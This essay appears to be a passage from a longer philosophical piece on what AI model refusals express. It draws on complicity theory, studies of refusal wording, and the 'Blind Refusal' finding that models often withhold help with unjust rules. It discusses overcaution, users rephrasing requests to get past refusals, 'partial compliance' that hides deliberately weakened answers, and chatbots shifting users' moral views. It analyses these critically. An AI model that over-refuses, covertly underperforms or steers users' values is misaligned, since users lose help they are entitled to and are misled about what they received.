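Carla's contribution is so small that complicity may hardly matter. Chiara Lepora and Robert Goodin, whose theory Katz builds on, multiply the badness of the main wrong by the size of the contribution. So Katz looks for reasons that don't depend on that size. Buying the dress conflicts with Carla's convictions, and it can express disregard for the people who made the dress. Katz thinks this is true even if nobody finds out. A shopkeeper who sells a knife to a man clearly planning a stabbing shows too little concern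 for the potential victims, even if the man later changes his mind. If Carla also campaigns against sweatshops, she shows the workers a lot of respect, but she could show slightly more by not buying the dress.

Katz considers this disregard a kind of offence, not a clear moral wrong. If Carla needs a dress for her daughter's first day at school and a fair-trade one costs three times as much, the burden on a poor family may outweigh the offence.

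An assistant that writes the café's fake review is more like the knife seller than Carla, because it supplies the means of deception directly to someone who has explained the plan. A beef recipe is much further from the harm. Lepora and Goodin think a contribution shrinks as more people contribute and as more choices remain before the wrong happens. After the assistant gives the recipe, the user must still decide whether to cook it, and the shop and the rancher must also make decisions.

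Refusing to take part therefore expresses most when the refuser could have helped, knew what the help was for, and would have contributed to something others can recognize as wrong. An assistant that can't post reviews online makes no statement by not posting one. If the refusal is meant as a protest, its target matters too. *Radical Protest and Moral Justification* (Blog of the APA, 2025) proposes that a fitting protest targets those responsible, avoids excess and responds adequately to the wrong. The café owner is responsible for the planned deception, but someone who wants to make stew for their family has almost no responsibility for how cattle are raised.

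Tena Thau doubts that avoiding complicity has any value apart from its effects. Jonathan Parry had defended the 2003 London march against the invasion of Iraq partly on the grounds that it preserved the marchers' integrity. Thau replied in *What's the Point of Protest? A Reply to Parry* (2023) that a better reason to join boycotts and similar campaigns is that they work. Thau thinks joining a boycott would no longer seem morally valuable if we knew it had no chance of making a difference. Thau also worries that people who feel free of complicity may neglect the work of ending the harm.

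This is a good reply to anyone who would make a large sacrifice purely to express something. It is less convincing when restraint requires no sacrifice. If Carla can buy an equally nice fair-trade dress at the same price, what the purchase expresses seems reason enough to choose it. An assistant's refusals usually do involve a sacrifice, because the user goes without the help they asked for.

### Who is refusing?

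When an assistant writes "I won't help with that", the "I" could mean the instance, the model or the company. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied how assistants explain their refusals. They sent 200 harmful prompts to each of 16 models, which complied at least partly 21% of the time. Some refusals gave no reason, and others cited inability, policy or ethics. Citing policy presents the limit as a rule that someone else imposed on the model, while citing ethics condemns the request and implicitly presents that judgment as the model's own. Most of the models favoured ethical reasons. In 2% of cases, a safety filter blocked the request, so there was no first-person refusal.

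Readers can't tell from the wording who is speaking, because a developer can train a model to use either kind. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) describes refusals as containing moral judgments that reflect values that people programmed into a system or that the system learned.

This is a reason to doubt that the output expresses any commitment of the assistant's own. People who commit themselves to something take responsibility for their future conduct, but an instance can't take responsibility for what the assistant does in the next conversation. The developer could also retrain the model to write fake reviews as confidently as it now refuses to. On this view, "I won't" resembles a recorded apology at a railway station, which a loudspeaker plays without being sorry.

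Passengers understand a recorded apology for a late train as the railway's apology, and they can fairly call it insincere if the trains are late every day. Katz uses T. M. Scanlon's idea that the meaning of an action is the significance other people have reason to assign to it. If that is right, a refusal can have a meaning even if neither the instance nor the model is committed to anything, as long as users have good grounds for seeing a policy behind it. They have better grounds if the developer publishes the policy and the assistant applies it consistently, especially when this loses customers. If the assistant refuses a café owner's request on Monday but complies on Tuesday because the owner has rephrased it, the owner has learned only which words to use.

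The commitment then most plausibly belongs to the company, which chooses the policy. Telling the owner that the company doesn't allow fake reviews is more candid than moral outrage from the assistant, and it lets them know whom to complain to. Li and colleagues see such wording as a way to avoid responsibility, but that criticism would be stronger if the model had made the decision.

If the company is the speaker, the refusal also loses some of what people admire in protest. Hill's protesters are appealing partly because they denounce injustice at some risk to themselves. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* mentions another meaning of "refusal", the resistance of marginalized communities to those with power over them. When a large company's product turns down a café owner, the company has most of the power and takes little risk.

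### From a personal stand to a public norm

If one guest at a dinner party turns down the beef, the others will probably see a personal choice. They can ask about it, and other guests may still eat the beef. An assistant that refuses the same request from millions of people can seem to be telling them what is generally acceptable. If every assistant refuses to write reviews of a café for its owner, the owner might conclude that respectable businesses don't write their own reviews, or just that technology companies disapprove.

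If users change their views because an assistant shows restraint, that change is an effect of the assistant's policy. It should be counted along with emissions and prevented purchases, and it could be harmful if the restraint expresses a bad norm.

Chatbots can change people's moral views when instructed to. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), 53 people rated moral scenarios, then discussed four of them with a chatbot instructed to change their judgments and four with an ordinary one. The instructed chatbot made some judgments stricter and others more lenient, by at least 0.7 standard deviations. Two weeks later these shifts had grown to more than one standard deviation, while the ordinary chatbot had produced no change. The participants didn't notice the attempt to persuade them.

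A one-sentence refusal influences users much less than a conversation about one moral question. In the experiment by Velez and colleagues, occasional arguments over eight weeks moved opinion by only about one percentage point. Neither study tested refusals, so we don't know how much a standard refusal changes what users think is right.

Any expressive reason to refuse to write a fake review must still apply if refusing changes nobody's views and every café owner gets the review elsewhere. Unlike influence on norms, such a reason doesn't clearly get stronger with the number of conversations, because a company that turns down a million fake reviews has taken a single position. The disrespect in writing them might accumulate, since each review misleads different readers, but the burden of refusals on users certainly adds up.

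A developer that mainly wants to express a view should therefore look for a way to do it with fewer drawbacks. Nozick similarly advised people whose symbolic acts have very bad consequences to find an alternative that is almost as satisfying and does less damage. To express concern about beef, the developer could publish an estimate of the emissions from its recipe suggestions and still give people recipes for beef stew. But publishing a statement against fake reviews wouldn't be enough if the assistant kept writing them, because the developer would look hypocritical.

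### What users take a refusal to mean

Users may not understand a refusal as the developer intends. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, 2026), 599 participants each judged 18 responses to general questions. Depending on the group, the system never refused, refused occasionally or refused often, and some refusals came with an explanation. Participants were most satisfied with correct answers, then false answers, then refusals, although they rated the false answers as less accurate than the correct ones. Explaining refusals helped when the system refused occasionally but not when it refused often.

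Participants didn't rate the answers of a system that sometimes refused as any more accurate than those of a system that never refused. Developers may therefore be wrong to hope that occasional refusals will make a system seem more careful. These refusals concerned missing or conflicting information, so people might react differently to moral ones. Nahar and colleagues cite earlier work by Pasch, which found that user approval fell substantially when a refusal was based on ethics.

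Moral language may make this worse. Li and colleagues found that refusals were often strongly judgmental, and they warn that users asking about sensitive subjects may feel shamed or provoked. They studied the wording of refusals, not users' reactions, so this worry is plausible but still needs testing.

Refusals can also express the wrong thing. In *Blind Refusal*, Pattison, Manuali and Lazar (2026) examined whether models distinguish rules that deserve obedience from rules that don't. They had a language model write 1,290 requests for help in breaking a rule. In a control group, the rule was fair. In the other cases, the authority was illegitimate, the rule was unjust or absurd, someone was applying it unfairly, or the user had a good reason for an exception. The authorities ranged from national governments to landlords. Automated checks removed cases where a reasonable person could defend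 the rule. They then collected answers from 18 model configurations and used GPT-5.4 to classify them.

The models didn't give the requested help in 75.4% of 19,430 responses about bad rules. These responses include outright refusals and deflections, such as offering sympathy or suggesting legal channels. The models helped in the other 24.6%, compared with 4.2% when the rule was fair, so they distinguished between bad and fair rules to some extent. Dangerous information doesn't explain most of the caution, because the models still withheld help in 59.6% of the cases that required no such information. 57.5% of the responses about bad rules included reasoning about whether the rule deserved obedience, but the models often withheld help anyway. This figure may be too high, since human reviewers found that GPT-5.4 tended to give models too much credit for such reasoning.

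The requests were artificial, and developers have released newer models since. The models also received only the user's account, while the judge had a description of what was wrong with the rule. An assistant has some reason to be careful when it can't check a tenant's story.

Simply refusing less wouldn't solve the problem. Grok 4 helped with 58% of requests to get around bad rules, but also with 33.5% of requests to get around fair ones. Suppose that out of 1,000 people who want to break a rule, 900 face a fair rule and 100 a bad one. At the models' average rates, an assistant would help about 25 people get around bad rules and 38 get around fair ones. At Grok 4's rates, it would help 58 people get around bad rules and about 300 get around fair ones.

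An assistant may give the same refusal to a tenant whose landlord discriminates against families and to one who wants to ignore a reasonable noise limit. The first tenant could fairly conclude that the assistant sides with landlords. If each refusal stands for a whole class of cases, as Nozick says an act done on principle does, the class here is rule-breaking in general. The policy then expresses deference to rules and little concern for the people they protect or harm.

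Pattison and colleagues also point to a harm that one cautious adviser wouldn't cause. People have long shared advice about unfair rules in public forums, where others can find it. If they instead ask assistants that refuse to answer, this public archive of advice stops growing.

### Four ways to hold back

An assistant can show restraint without refusing. The forms below differ in what a user can learn from them and whether the user can object.

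| Form of restraint | What it expresses to the user | Cost to the user | Can the user contest it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | The company won't take part | Losing the help, and perhaps feeling judged | Yes, but winning the argument in one conversation leaves the policy unchanged |
| Caution | Concern about the harm, and sometimes suspicion | Time spent reading, and perhaps irritation | Yes, by ignoring it or replying |
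| Offered alternative | An objection to the method, with some regard for the goal | Small if the alternative serves the goal | Yes, by turning it down |
| Unannounced default | Nothing | A worse result for users who would have preferred another option | They can ask for something else, but can't object to a policy they don't know about |

Adding a caution is a strange way to object to something clearly wrong, because the assistant still takes part in it. If it wrote the fake review and added that fake reviews mislead people, it would be criticizing its own action. A caution makes more sense for a beef recipe, where the decision belongs to the user, but even five seconds of reading time can outweigh the benefit of the emissions the average reply prevents.

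Offering an alternative avoids some of these problems. Li and colleagues found that models mostly softened their refusals this way. Earlier work by Wester and colleagues, summarized by Nahar and colleagues, found that brief refusals especially frustrated people, who responded better to refusals that informed or redirected them. If the assistant gives the café owner a good message inviting real customers to leave reviews, the owner learns that it objects to the deception, not to their wish for more business.

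Users may be happiest with restraint they don't notice. *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025) compares five strategies, from direct refusal to full compliance. One, partial compliance, gives general information but leaves out anything the user could act on, and never mentions a refusal. Li and colleagues report that users viewed direct refusals more negatively than partial compliance. A developer that looked only at satisfaction scores would have a reason to hide its assistant's restraint.

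*Let Them Down Easy!* describes partial compliance as creating "an illusion of compliance". If an assistant deliberately wrote the café owner a useless review and presented it as its best work, it would be deceiving its user. Listing lentils first is more honest, because some dish has to come first and the user gets a complete recipe. But the user still doesn't know that emissions influenced the order, so the default can't serve as a message to them. If Katz is right about hidden acts, the default can still show respect for people whom climate change harms.

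So the form of restraint that may prevent the most emissions with the least inconvenience also communicates the least. A developer can partly fix this by publishing the assistant's defaults, training it to explain them truthfully when asked, and letting users turn them off. People who only want a recipe lose no time, and anyone who thinks a recipe assistant should ignore emissions can change the setting or complain to the company.
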